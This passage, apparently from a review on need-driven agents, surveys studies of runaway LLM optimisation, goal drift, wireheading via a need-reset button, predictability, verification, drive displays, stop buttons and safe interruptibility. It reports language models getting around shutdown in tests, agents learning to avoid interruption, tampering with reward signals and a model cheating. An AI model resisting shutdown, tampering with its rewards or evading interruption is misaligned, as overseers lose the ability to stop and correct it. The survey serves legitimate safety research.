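The models typically behaved well for a while, then failed long before the context window was full. Once a model had failed, it usually did not recover.

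Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not give failure rates. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averaging the trials would hide the patterns, because failures start at different steps and can affect either variable. This is a good reason not to average, but they could still have counted the failed trials. The published examples show that these models can fail in this way, but not how often.

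#### Maximising or continuing a pattern

In one trial with two targets, GPT-4o-mini consumed 15, 20 and then 25 units of the second resource in successive steps. Its consumption kept rising, with a few interruptions, until it was consuming 325 units at step 99 and was almost 11,000 units above its target. In a trial with two goals and a hint to balance them, it divided its ten units 5–5, 4–6, 3–7, 2–8, 1–9 and 0–10, then gave all ten to the second goal for the remaining 94 steps.

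Pihlakas and Kuriakose think the models' behaviour resembles that of runaway maximisers, and they suggest several explanations. The models may fall back on maximising when they are confused, perhaps because they were trained with reinforcement learning. Developers may have trained them on weighted sums of objectives, which do not reward balance. Long, repetitive tasks may push a model's internal activity into an unusual state. The model may also imitate its own recent answers.

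The examples fit imitation best, since both are simple number series and each answer is the obvious next term. Maximization wouldn't explain why a model raised its consumption by exactly five units at a time, or moved from 5–5 to 0–10 in steps of one. GPT-4o-mini also didn't abandon its other target in the first example's published steps. It kept the first variable within 10 units of its target while the second grew out of control. In their post, Pihlakas and colleagues say only that the models sometimes neglected one of the two objectives.

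A later abstract of *BioBlue* gives imitation as its main hypothesis, but does not explain why the failures appear only when there are several objectives. Perhaps a single variable forces the model to respond to a new random change at every step, which breaks up any pattern before it forms. With two variables, the model might let one follow a pattern while it attends to the other.

Research on goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its assigned goal, also suggests that earlier text influences agents' behavior. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested agents in a simulated stock market. All of them drifted to some extent when they met competing objectives or had spent a long time on an intermediate goal. They drifted more by failing to sell unsuitable stocks than by making bad trades, and pattern-matching seemed to be an important factor.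 *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent agents kept to their goal well under pressure, but often drifted if their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had drifted. A current model that starts with a clean record might therefore do better than the two models in BioBlue, but a bad pattern in its context could still mislead it.

The BioBlue models had no drives of their own. They read about their targets and rewards, and nothing outside the models checked their choices. A program that calculated each shortfall and never consumed more than that amount would have prevented the runaway consumption. The results suggest that designers can't safely rely on a model to respect set points written in its prompt.

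### A button that resets the needs

Software that stores needs outside the model has a different weakness, because an agent may find a way to change the stored values. Researchers call this wireheading, which means that the agent changes its reward signal, or the data it is based on, instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. Bounded needs might prevent wireheading because they leave the agent little to gain from it, and Metoyer tested whether they do.

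The agent had 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world called DoorKey. Reaching the goal earned up to 1 point, and faster solutions earned more. Besides its growing need to explore, the agent had similar needs to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5, so the drive (the sum of their squares) started at 0.75, and the agent could never gain more than 0.75 from its needs in one episode.

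One of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing. In some runs, Metoyer turned it into a button that reset all three needs to zero. Pressing it on the first step earned the full 0.75 at once.

Agents trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm used in the food-sharing experiments) solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the button and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, unlocking a door and picking up a ball, they succeeded in all 20 runs without the button and in none of 20 with it.

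The reward did not favour this failure. The shortest solution to DoorKey typically takes 17 steps, which earns about 0.98 for the task. An agent can earn 0.75 by pressing the button and then solve the task as well. Metoyer checked 200 layouts and found a route on each that earned at least 1.46 in total, after discounting. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75, and the trained agents earned about 0.7. The best policy presses the button once or twice and still solves the task, so the failure came from the learning process. Metoyer ran this check after the experiments, and it assumes that the agent can see the whole layout, whereas the trained agents saw only part of it at a time.

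#### What the agents did instead

These agents mostly wandered, although the word "wireheading" suggests an agent that presses its button constantly. In 73–92% of episodes they got as far as taking the key, but they rarely used it, and got through the door in just 14–17%. They pressed the button on 6–10% of steps when needs grew slowly, less than the 14% expected from random choice, and on 19–27% when needs grew faster.

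Metoyer offers an explanation but does not test it. An agent that acts at random presses the button about 91 times in a full episode, or once every seven steps. At the slower growth rate, each need rises by only about 0.04 in that time, so the drive stays below 0.01. An agent that has learned nothing therefore already receives almost all the reward available from its needs. The frequent small rewards from the button may then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. Of the 80 agents, 79 reached the goal at least once, half of them within about 27,000 of their two million training steps. But of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task before they declined.

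Needs helped agents solve DoorKey, but not when the agents had a button that reset those needs. With the slower growth rate and PPO's usual scaling of its learning signal, agents with needs and no button solved the task in 20 of 20 runs. Agents with only the task reward solved it in 11, and agents with needs and a button solved it in 1.

An agent that wanders with its needs satisfied is useless but mostly harmless, rather like the resting agent Pihlakas describes. It becomes dangerous if one of its needs is meant to protect people and the agent can satisfy that need without protecting them. Suppose a hospital robot needs to keep its distance from patients but can reset its distance reading. If it does so, its drive to move away will be low even when it is about to run into someone.

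#### Putting a price on the button

Metoyer then charged the agent for each press, using the slower growth rate.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

With a penalty of 0.1 per press, a random agent would lose about 9 points over its 91 presses, far more than the 0.75 it could gain. Every run solved the task, though the agents learned more slowly than agents without a button. In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops pressing when the penalty exceeds about 0.011. Metoyer didn't test penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the penalty at which PPO recovers is unknown.

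A designer has to detect tampering to penalize it, and a designer who can detect it may be able to block it. But some tampering has drawbacks for the agent even when nobody detects it. For example, a robot that had to drive to the basement to reset its battery gauge would lose time it could have spent delivering parcels.

#### Relieving the same need again and again

Some agents without a button got stuck in a different behavior, which Metoyer calls farming. They repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again because each pick-up relieved a need. In DoorKey with the usual scaling, none of 20 agents farmed when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 did at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30.

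Farming also scored poorly on the agents' own reward, because their other needs kept growing while they played with the key. At an even faster growth rate, farmers averaged −0.94 points in later tests, although they could always have earned at least 0.97 by solving the task. A designer who makes needs grow quickly so that the agent attends to them may therefore get an agent that attends to only one. In the second task, repeated pick-ups appeared early in training but almost disappeared by the end.

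These results come from a single-author preprint on two small tasks. Metoyer wrote down the predictions for each round in advance, and the evidence did not support 9 of the 23 hypotheses. One of these was that a penalty of 0.1 would be too low to restore the task, and several others concerned the causes of farming. The evidence did support the predictions that the button would displace the task and that it would do so in the second task too. But Metoyer tested only one learning algorithm and did not vary its entropy setting, which controls how strongly training encourages random behaviour. Since the agents with a button acted almost at random, a different setting might have changed the result.

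## How predictable graded and threshold-based agents are

A robot can be easy to predict in one way and hard to predict in another. A nurse who meets a delivery robot in a hospital corridor wants to know what it will do next, the logistics manager wants to know how often the fleet will be charging, and an engineer about to move the robots to a new building wants to know how they will behave in untested conditions.

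*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) makes a similar split for AI agents. It separates consistency, which is whether an agent behaves the same way when run repeatedly under identical conditions, from robustness, which is whether it copes or fails abruptly when conditions change. (It reserves the word "predictability" for whether a system can recognise that it is likely to fail.)

### Two delivery robots

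The following two robots are invented for illustration, and their figures come from arithmetic, not from tests. Let b be the charge as a fraction of a full battery. The threshold robot charges whenever b is below 0.2 and otherwise delivers. The graded robot charges with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−20(0.2 − b)))

This is the softmax rule from the first delivery example, with the tendency to deliver fixed at 0.8 and a temperature of 0.05.

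Suppose the battery gauge can be wrong by 0.02. If the charge is 0.19 and the gauge reads 0.21, the threshold robot keeps delivering when it should charge. The same error lowers the graded robot's chance of charging from 55% to 45%. An error of this size changes that chance by at most 10 percentage points at any charge.

The graded robot is less sensitive to its gauge, but its next action is harder to predict. An observer who knows the charge to within 2 percentage points can predict the threshold robot's action with certainty except between 18% and 22%. For the graded robot, the best prediction has more than a 1% chance of being wrong whenever the charge is below 43%, and a 50% chance at 20% charge.

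At 40% charge, the threshold robot never leaves its work. The graded robot leaves in 1.8% of its decisions, which sounds negligible. But the chance that it leaves at least once in 100 independent decisions is

1 − (1 − 0.018)^100

or about 84%. The opposite mistake is less of a worry. At 10% charge the graded robot still chooses to deliver 12% of the time, but it soon gets to choose again. If its charge hardly changes in the meantime, the chance that it delivers five times in a row is about 0.002%.

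The formula describes a single decision, so an observer also needs to know how often the robot decides. Lewis and Cañamero's Nao robot chose between behaviours eight times a second. At that rate, the graded robot at 60% charge would set off for the charger after about six minutes on average, although the chance at each decision is only 0.03%.

The logistics manager has an easier prediction to make than the nurse. Nobody can say in which decisions the graded robots will leave their work, but the manager doesn't need to know that. In 10,000 independent decisions at 40% charge, the robots should leave about 180 times, and the actual number will usually lie between 150 and 210.

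### Rare acts at scale

Someone who watches the graded robot make 100 decisions at 40% charge has a 16% chance of never seeing it leave, and might conclude that it never does. Developers of language models face a larger version of this problem, because they test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then deploy it to answer billions.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that a small test would miss. They gave each query an elicitation probability, which is the chance that one response to it shows a given behaviour, such as explaining how to make chlorine gas. If n queries have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one such response is

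1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the robot's formula with a separate probability for each decision. If a thousand queries each have a 0.07% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 50%. The chance is about the same for 999 harmless queries and one that fails half the time. Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often comes from a few high-risk queries.

They therefore forecast the highest probabilities, which, after a suitable transformation, rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extended it. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the probability for the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and their base models.

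The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The method also assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. It helps answer the manager's question about frequency, but the engineer with a new building cannot rely on it.

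### Why a graded drive can still produce a jump

A winner-take-all robot switches abruptly between delivering and charging even though its drive is graded. It chooses the action with the highest score, no matter how small the margin, so it switches as soon as one score overtakes the other, even when both change smoothly.

Random choice removes the jump by making the odds depend on that distance. The number 20 in the robot's formula sets how steeply the odds change, and the table shows the effect of changing it.

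| Steepness | Largest shift from a gauge error of 0.02 | Chance of charging at 40% | At least once in 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 points | 27% | almost certain |
| 20 | 10 points | 1.8% | 84% |
| 50 | 24 points | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 76 points | practically zero | practically zero |
| Threshold rule | 100 points | zero | zero |

A steeper formula makes stray trips to the charger rarer and the robot more sensitive to its gauge. As the steepness grows without limit, the formula approaches the threshold rule.

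Only the probabilities are continuous. To pick an act, the robot's program draws a random number and compares it with the probability, so the choice still depends on a cut-off.

Lamport (2012), in *Buridan's Principle*, argues that no physical mechanism can turn a continuous input into a discrete choice within a guaranteed time. He uses the old example of an ass between two bales of hay. If the ass starts at either bale, it stays there. Its position a day later depends continuously on where it started, so from some starting points it must still be between the bales at that time. Noise doesn't solve this, because it is as likely to keep the ass undecided as to free it.

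In a computer circuit, the chance of indecision falls exponentially with the time allowed, so engineers can make it negligible by waiting slightly longer. Indecision is therefore unlikely to be a problem for a delivery robot that compares two stored numbers. The effect is easier to see in drives that suppress each other. In the equation used earlier for two such drives, z changes at the rate z − z³ when the needs are equal. It takes about 6 units of time for z to reach 0.5 from 0.001 and about 13 from 0.000001, so an observer who knows which drive will win may still be wrong about when.

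#### Small changes to a reward

Learned behaviour can jump for the same reason. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies how an agent's best policy depends on its reward function. As in Q-learning, the value of an action assumes that the agent acts optimally afterwards. If no reward changes by more than ε, no value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The values therefore change smoothly with the rewards, but the best policy may still jump.

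Suppose a robot can reach the pharmacy through a ward or around it, and both routes are equally valuable. If the designer adds a tiny bonus to the route through the ward, the best policy sends every delivery that way. Xu proves that such a jump is always possible at a tie between a finite number of actions. He raises the value of one tied action slightly, derives the reward function that produces the new values, and shows that it is almost identical to the original. Choosing by coin toss at ties doesn't prevent the jump, because the chance of each route still goes from 50% to 0 or 100% when the tie breaks.

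The change of route barely affects the robot's reward, but it matters if the routes differ in something the reward leaves out, such as noise beside patients' beds.

Xu shows that entropy regularisation removes the jump. During training, the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices random, and a number α sets the size of the bonus. The best policy is then a softmax with α as its temperature, and no action's probability can change by more than

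ε / (2α(1 − γ))

With ε at 0.001, α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the limit is 5 percentage points. If γ is 0.99 instead, the limit is 50 points. The guarantee is therefore weak for an agent that looks far ahead, although the actual change may be much smaller than the limit.

Xu also trained a large model that handles text and images, using separate reward models for safety, human values and general quality. A slight change to the safety reward led to large differences on several benchmarks, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. These results fit the theory, but Xu describes only one trained model for each condition, and he notes that noise in training makes even repeated runs differ. Several runs with the same rewards would show how much of the difference was noise.

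#### Rewarding or penalising randomness

*Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023) recommends penalizing entropy, the opposite of Xu's bonus. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. A coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has none. The graded robot's choice has an entropy of 1 bit at 20% charge and about 0.13 bits at 40%, while the threshold robot's is zero at every charge for an observer who sees the same gauge as the robot. The method subtracts a multiple of the average entropy of the agent's path from its reward, so the agent gives up some reward to become easier to predict.

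Some evidence suggests that agents are easier to predict when their paths have lower entropy. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018) found that, in a simulated grid world, stricter tasks made agents' paths less random, and that an observer then needed fewer observations on average to predict them.

A designer therefore has to decide which kind of prediction matters more. The bonus protects the policy from jumping when someone slightly adjusts the reward, but it makes single acts harder to predict. The penalty has the opposite effects. Neither helps much in predicting what the agent will do in unfamiliar conditions, because a consistent agent can still do something its designer never expected.

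### Checking every case

If a threshold controller has four needs with one threshold each, every situation falls into one of 16 combinations of met and unmet needs. A tester can try them all, along with readings just above and below each threshold. A tester who doesn't know where a threshold lies can locate it to within one percentage point in seven tests, each halving the remaining range. If each need has a latch, the number of combinations rises to 256, because each need then has four possible states (low, high, in between with the latch on, and in between with the latch off).

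Engineers can hand this work to a model checker, a program that explores every state a controller and its surroundings can reach. The checker either confirms that a stated rule always holds or returns a sequence of events that breaks it. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes one for behaviour trees, a common way to write switching controllers for robots. The robot runs through its tree repeatedly. Some branches try their options in order until one works, and others carry out steps in order until one fails. The branches end in conditions to check, such as whether the battery is critical, and actions, such as landing.

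Researchers rebuilt a published behavior tree controller for a drone and found that it did not always obey the rule that the drone must land when its battery is critical. Some parts of the tree have memory, so they resume an unfinished branch instead of starting again from the top. If the drone was already responding to a low battery when the charge became critical, the tree could resume that response and skip the check that would have made the drone land. The earlier verification missed this flaw because it did not include a rule about the battery.

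The way a controller is written also affects how long the check takes. The model checker took 87 seconds to cover about 7 million reachable states and confirm that the drone stayed within its height limits. When Serbinowska and colleagues moved the tree's memory into shared variables, the number of states fell to about 95,000 and the check took half a second.

A proof of this kind applies to a model of the robot. BehaVerify's model puts the drone on a grid and assumes that nothing around it changes while the program runs through the tree. The program on the robot may also differ from the model. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) reduces this risk by translating any behaviour tree into a formal model that engineers can check and then run directly on the robot.

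#### Checking an agent that chooses at random

The graded delivery robot is also simple enough to check completely, since a gauge with 3,000 levels would give only 3,000 probabilities. But the rule being checked must allow for chance. One of BehaVerify's examples is a drone that moves in a random direction at each step. The model checker rejects the rule that the drone always reaches its goal eventually, because it could fly north and south forever. It accepts the weaker rule that the drone can always still reach its goal.

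The same check on the graded robot would show that it could keep delivering until its battery is flat. This is true, but the chance that the robot chooses to deliver ten times in a row at 10% charge is less than one in a billion. To tell a possible failure from a likely one, an engineer needs a checker that calculates probabilities.

Randomness can also prevent a failure. Serbinowska and colleagues tested two neural networks that steered a drone around 22 obstacles on a ten-by-ten grid. The inputs were four whole numbers giving the positions of the drone and its goal, so the program could list each network's output for all 10,000 combinations. One network had got every training example right, and the other had got 99.95% of them right. Neither ever flew the drone into an obstacle, but only the first always brought it to a reachable goal. The second could choose a move that left the drone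 where it was, and because the inputs hadn't changed, it chose the same move again at the next step. On some journeys the drone therefore never arrived, even though the network's error rate was only 0.05%. An occasional random move would probably have freed it.

### Sampling when there are too many cases

Those networks had 1,000 neurons each, and the program could check them because they had so few possible inputs. Four inputs with 100 levels each would have 100 million combinations, and the possible inputs to a policy that reads continuous values can't all be listed.

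One alternative is reachability analysis. An engineer starts with a set of states, such as every charge between 30% and 35%, and computes a region that is certain to contain every state the robot could reach from there. If the region never includes a flat battery, the robot won't run out of charge. The region has to be larger than the set of states the robot can actually reach in order to guarantee this, and the excess can build up with each step until the analysis can no longer prove that a safe robot is safe.

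Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, report that most successes with this approach have come from small simulated systems. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit at controllers with hundreds of neurons, while the planners it addresses have millions. It has the large planner propose a path and a small controller follow it, so that only the small controller needs a full proof. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tries to extend the analysis itself by working forwards from the starting states and backwards from a target set. It also notes that industry widely uses sampling instead, which works on large systems but gives no formal guarantee.

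Sampling is more informative when behaviour changes gradually. The graded delivery robot's chance of charging changes by at most 5 percentage points for each point of charge, so a tester who knows that chance at every whole percentage of charge knows it to within 2.5 points everywhere in between. Manganaris and colleagues describe a method that applies this idea to learned controllers. It simulates many starting points, estimates how fast the outcome can change between them, and uses the estimate to certify the points it didn't simulate. If the controller's behaviour changes abruptly between two samples, the estimate may be too low and the certificate wrong.

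The number of samples also grows quickly with the number of needs. To have a 95% chance of seeing an act that occurs 1.8% of the time, a tester has to watch about 165 decisions at each combination of need levels. Four needs with ten levels each have 10,000 combinations, so the tester would have to watch about 1.65 million decisions. Search algorithms can reduce the work by looking for starting points that lead to failure, a method known as falsification. Finding one failure shows that a rule doesn't hold, but a search that finds none may have missed one.

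Testers who leave out combinations of conditions may miss the ones that matter. An urgent parcel moved the winner-take-all delivery robot's switching point from 40% charge to 15%, so a tester who varied only the battery level would record 40% and be badly wrong on a busy day. The same tester would correctly predict a robot with a fixed 20% rule, because that robot ignores the queue. The fixed rule can still be a poor one, since the robot will predictably run flat in a new building where the nearest charger is farther away than it can travel on 20% charge.

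If a person wrote the graded formula, the engineer can work out in advance how an urgent parcel will affect it. If the robot learned its policy, there may be no readable formula, and Manganaris and colleagues list poor performance in unfamiliar conditions as a known weakness of learned policies. For the engineer with a new building, a readable rule is probably more useful than a threshold.

Language-model agents are the hardest case. Most verification tools cannot yet handle transformers, the networks these models use, though Manganaris and colleagues mention some early attempts. Developers of these agents have to rely mainly on sampling, and on forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues for behavior the samples miss.

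## Monitoring and interrupting agents that have drives

Testing never covers everything an agent might do, so people also need a way to watch and stop it while it works. Suppose a hospital porter sees a delivery robot turn into a side corridor. If its screen shows a drive to charge of 0.61 and a tendency to deliver of 0.60, the porter knows it turned because it needed to charge. A few minutes earlier, the screen would have shown the drive to charge at 0.57 and rising, so the porter could have expected the robot to leave its work soon.

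A threshold robot can give the same warning if the porter can see its battery gauge and knows the 20% rule. Drive levels are more useful when several things affect the switching point, because the porter doesn't have to work out how the robot weighs an urgent parcel against a low battery. They can also reveal differences that don't show in movement, and would distinguish Lewis and Cañamero's two idealised robots, which moved identically.

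### Showing drives to untrained observers

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested such a display on people who knew nothing about the robot. The small tracked robot searched an enclosed area for people and had six drives, each triggered by certain conditions. "Protect Motors", for example, stopped the robot and signalled for help when the motors drew too much current. A screen showed the drives by name and highlighted each one as it took effect.

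In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot, and 23 of them also saw the display. In the second, 55 adults at a science centre in Bristol watched the robot itself, 27 of them with the display switched on. Participants then explained what the robot was doing and why, and a researcher scored their answers for accuracy.

| | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
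| Accuracy, video (out of 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Accuracy, live robot (out of 6) | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's aim, video | 68% | 74% |
| Said they understood the robot's aim, live robot | 50% | 89% |

The display improved accuracy in both experiments (p = 0.0065 and p = 0.0013), but people who saw it still earned little more than half the marks. Their share may have been less than half in the live experiment, because the researchers added a fourth question worth two marks but still give the maximum as 6. Most people who saw the video without the display thought they understood the robot's aim, although their average score was under a third of the maximum. One participant with a technical degree thought the robot might be about to throw something into a bucket.

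Some of the improvement may have come from reading labels such as "Detect Human", which contain much of the answer. A comparison with a printed list of the drives would have helped to test this. The display showed only which drives were active, not how strong the others were, so the experiments tested whether it helped people understand the robot's behaviour, not whether it warned them of changes.

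The robot's "Sleep" drive shows why a warning may need to include more than the drive's level. The drive's priority rises steadily with time, but the robot sleeps only when it is near an obstacle, so that nobody trips over it in the open. An observer who saw only the rising priority would not know when the robot would stop. People can also miss an explanation that is in front of them. The display highlighted "Sleep" whenever the robot shut down to save power, but only one of the 23 people who saw the display in the video worked out what was happening.

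#### Later tests

In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) moved the display to a phone app that showed the same robot's drives beside the camera's view of it. Among those who answered the question, 17 of 20 people with the app would trust such a robot in their home, compared with 11 of 20 without it. This was one of about fifteen comparisons, so its p-value of 0.038 is weak evidence. The researchers didn't score the accuracy of people's explanations, so the study can't replicate the main 2017 result. They suggest that people trusted the robot more because the app showed it had no recording equipment, but one app user still thought it was taking pictures.

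A robot can also announce its drives aloud. Wortham and Rogers, in *The Muttering Robot*, found that this improved people's understanding about as much as the visual display had. Wortham worked on all three studies, so an independent test would still be valuable. Such displays could also help designers, who have difficulty understanding their own robots' behaviour by watching them, according to Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson in *Robot transparency*.

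For someone standing in a corridor, a robot's route may matter more than its drives. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes a phone app that shows a robot's destination, planned path and safety zone. The app's 58 users averaged 86.5% on questions about what the robot was doing and where it was safe to stand. The university says the app made people better at anticipating the robot, but reports no comparison with people who didn't use it.

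### Whether the displayed drive governs behaviour

A display of drives explains an agent's behaviour only if those drives affect what it does. An engineer can check this in a hand-written controller by reading the program, but a trained agent may have learned to ignore a variable that its designer considers important. If its learned table has no entry for battery level, as in Shan and colleagues' navigation agents, the displayed drive can rise without changing which action the agent prefers.

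Watching an agent's drive and behavior together may not reveal whether the drive causes the behavior. If a robot always charges at noon, when its battery happens to be low, its drive appears to explain the trip. An engineer can test this by making the battery gauge read full at noon and changing nothing else. If the robot still goes to the charger, it is probably following the clock. Steering a language model's internal activity is the same kind of test. The test has to cover many situations, because the drive may affect the network's behavior in some and not in others.

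Mikeda and Goertzel want their conversational agent's motivational variables to constrain its choices in this causal sense. The program would also log the agent's choice before any text appears, so an overseer could distinguish deliberate silence from a failure to reply. They acknowledge that such a system might learn to simulate compliance while pursuing something else, and recommend recording its internal state, actions and confidence. An auditor could check those records for mismatches, but they would not reveal a motive that the variables don't represent.

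### Alarms on graded signals

An overseer who can't watch a screen all day may want an alarm that sounds when a drive reaches a certain level. A lower level gives more warning but causes more false alarms. Suppose a delivery robot leaves its work when its drive to charge reaches 0.6, and its battery loses one percentage point every three minutes. The table uses invented figures for 100 shifts. The robot leaves its work before the shift ends in 25 of them.

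| Alarm sounds at a drive of | Warning before the robot leaves | Shifts with an alarm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 60 minutes | 80 | 55 |
| 0.50 | 30 minutes | 50 | 25 |
| 0.55 | 15 minutes | 35 | 10 |

Crossing the alarm's threshold doesn't change what the robot does. If a noisy gauge makes the alarm flicker on and off, the designer can add a latch so that the alarm starts at 0.50 and stops only when the drive falls below 0.45.

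An alarm based on only one drive will sound at the wrong time when other tendencies change. If an urgent parcel raises the tendency to deliver to 0.85, an alarm set to sound when the drive to charge reaches 0.50 sounds an hour and three-quarters before the robot leaves. If an empty queue lowers the tendency to deliver to 0.20, the robot leaves long before the alarm sounds. The designer could set the alarm to sound when the gap between the two tendencies shrinks to 0.1, which gives half an hour's warning in both cases. But if the queue empties suddenly while the drive to charge is at 0.30, the robot leaves at once, and no alarm based on these two numbers can give any warning.

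False alarms are a bigger problem when the behaviour is rare. An alarm triggered by Anthropic's "desperate" pattern, which strengthened before a model cheated, might catch cheating early. Suppose a model cheats in 10 of 10,000 sessions, and the alarm sounds in 9 of those 10 and in 5% of the other sessions. It will sound about 509 times, and fewer than 2% of those alarms will be correct. The alarm might still be worth having if it only triggers a quick check, such as extra tests on the model's code, but not if it shuts the model down each time.

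### A stop command that competes with drives

An overseer who sees a problem coming also needs to be able to stop the agent. Suppose the designer of a hypothetical delivery robot treats stopping as one more drive, with a strength of 0.6 whenever someone presses the stop button. The drive to charge equals the fraction of the battery that is empty, and the tendency to deliver is 0.5 for an ordinary parcel and 0.85 for an urgent one. The robot acts on the strongest tendency. The table is calculated from these rules.

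| Battery | Drive to charge | Stop pressed, ordinary parcel | Stop pressed, urgent parcel | Stop as an override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | stops | keeps delivering | stops |
| 41% | 0.59 | stops | keeps delivering | stops |
| 39% | 0.61 | goes to charger | keeps delivering | stops |
| 10% | 0.90 | goes to charger | goes to charger | stops |

With an ordinary parcel, the robot obeys the button at 90% charge but not below 40%. A tester who tested only freshly charged robots with ordinary parcels would find that the button worked every time.

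The designer could raise the strength of stopping to 1.1, more than any single drive can reach. That works under winner-take-all but can fail under voting, which adds drives together. At 30% charge, a trip to the lift might score 0.7 for leading to the charger and 0.5 for leading to the parcel's destination, a total of 1.2, which exceeds the 1.1 for stopping. If the robot instead chooses randomly, using softmax with a temperature of 0.1, and stopping has its original strength of 0.6, the robot ignores the button in 27% of its decisions even at 90% charge with an ordinary parcel.

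An override avoids these problems because it isn't compared with the drives. The program can check for a stop signal in every cycle and ignore the drives when it finds one, or a separate circuit can cut power to the motors. The check can still fail if the program skips it, as the drone controller sometimes did with its check for a critically low battery.

### Learning to avoid being stopped

Even with a working override, an agent that learns may avoid the places or actions that lead people to use it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, and it gets no reward. Ignoring travel time, carrying boxes then earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns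 to stay indoors, even though the person only wanted to protect it from the rain.

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, and to have the agent learn as if it will never be interrupted again. Whether the agent does so depends on its learning algorithm. In another of their examples, an agent can stay where nobody interrupts it and earn 0.9 per step, or move somewhere it earns 1 per step, except on steps when it is interrupted, which earn nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8. Moving is worth 2 if there are no interruptions, but less than 1.75 if they happen at least half the time.

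Q-learning assumes the agent will make the best choices afterwards, so it still learns that moving is worth 2. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, learns from the actions the agent actually takes, including those forced on it, so it learns to stay away. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa learn as if the agent had chosen its next action itself.

The same difference would matter for a robot with a drive to charge. When staff stop it in the corridor, its battery keeps draining while it waits, so if its reward is drive reduction, each stop brings negative rewards. A robot trained with ordinary Sarsa might learn to avoid the ward where staff stop it most often.

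#### Limits of the guarantee

Orseau and Armstrong's proofs require the stop button to fail sometimes during training. If people always stopped the agent at the same place, it could never learn what lies beyond that place, so the chance that the button works has to start below 100% and approach it gradually. In one schedule they prove sufficient, with its constant set to 1, the button still fails about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller constant makes the button more reliable but gives the agent less chance to explore.

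"Safely Interruptible Agents" also leaves open whether every learning algorithm can be made safe to interrupt, and names policy search as a doubtful case. PPO, the algorithm used to train Metoyer's agents and the food-sharing agents, is a policy search method. Planned stops are another open problem. If staff switch a robot off at 2 a.m. every night, it should finish its delivery and park somewhere sensible beforehand, but an agent that acts as if nobody will ever stop it has no reason to do so.

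### Shutdown tests on language models

Language-model agents can resist a shutdown even if they have never experienced one, because they can read about it and work out that it would interrupt their task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews a test by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the prompt included an instruction to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was instructed that shutdown took priority over everything else.

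In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a Google DeepMind team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 trials per condition. The team counted a trial as compliant only if the model's next action allowed the shutdown, so the failures include harmless acts such as saving its work.

| Condition | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
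| Told that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| Same, and told that it would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown requested after the task was finished | 100% |

The researchers conclude that the resistance came from unclear instructions, not from a drive to survive. A commenter replied that the model may still have treated avoiding shutdown as a way to finish its task, but given more weight to an explicit instruction. Both explanations fit the results. Either way, the instruction to shut down worked like the delivery robot's stop drive, which competes with the task and can be outweighed by it. Testing the model only after it had finished its task would have missed the problem, just as testing the robot only on a full battery would. Even 1,000 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

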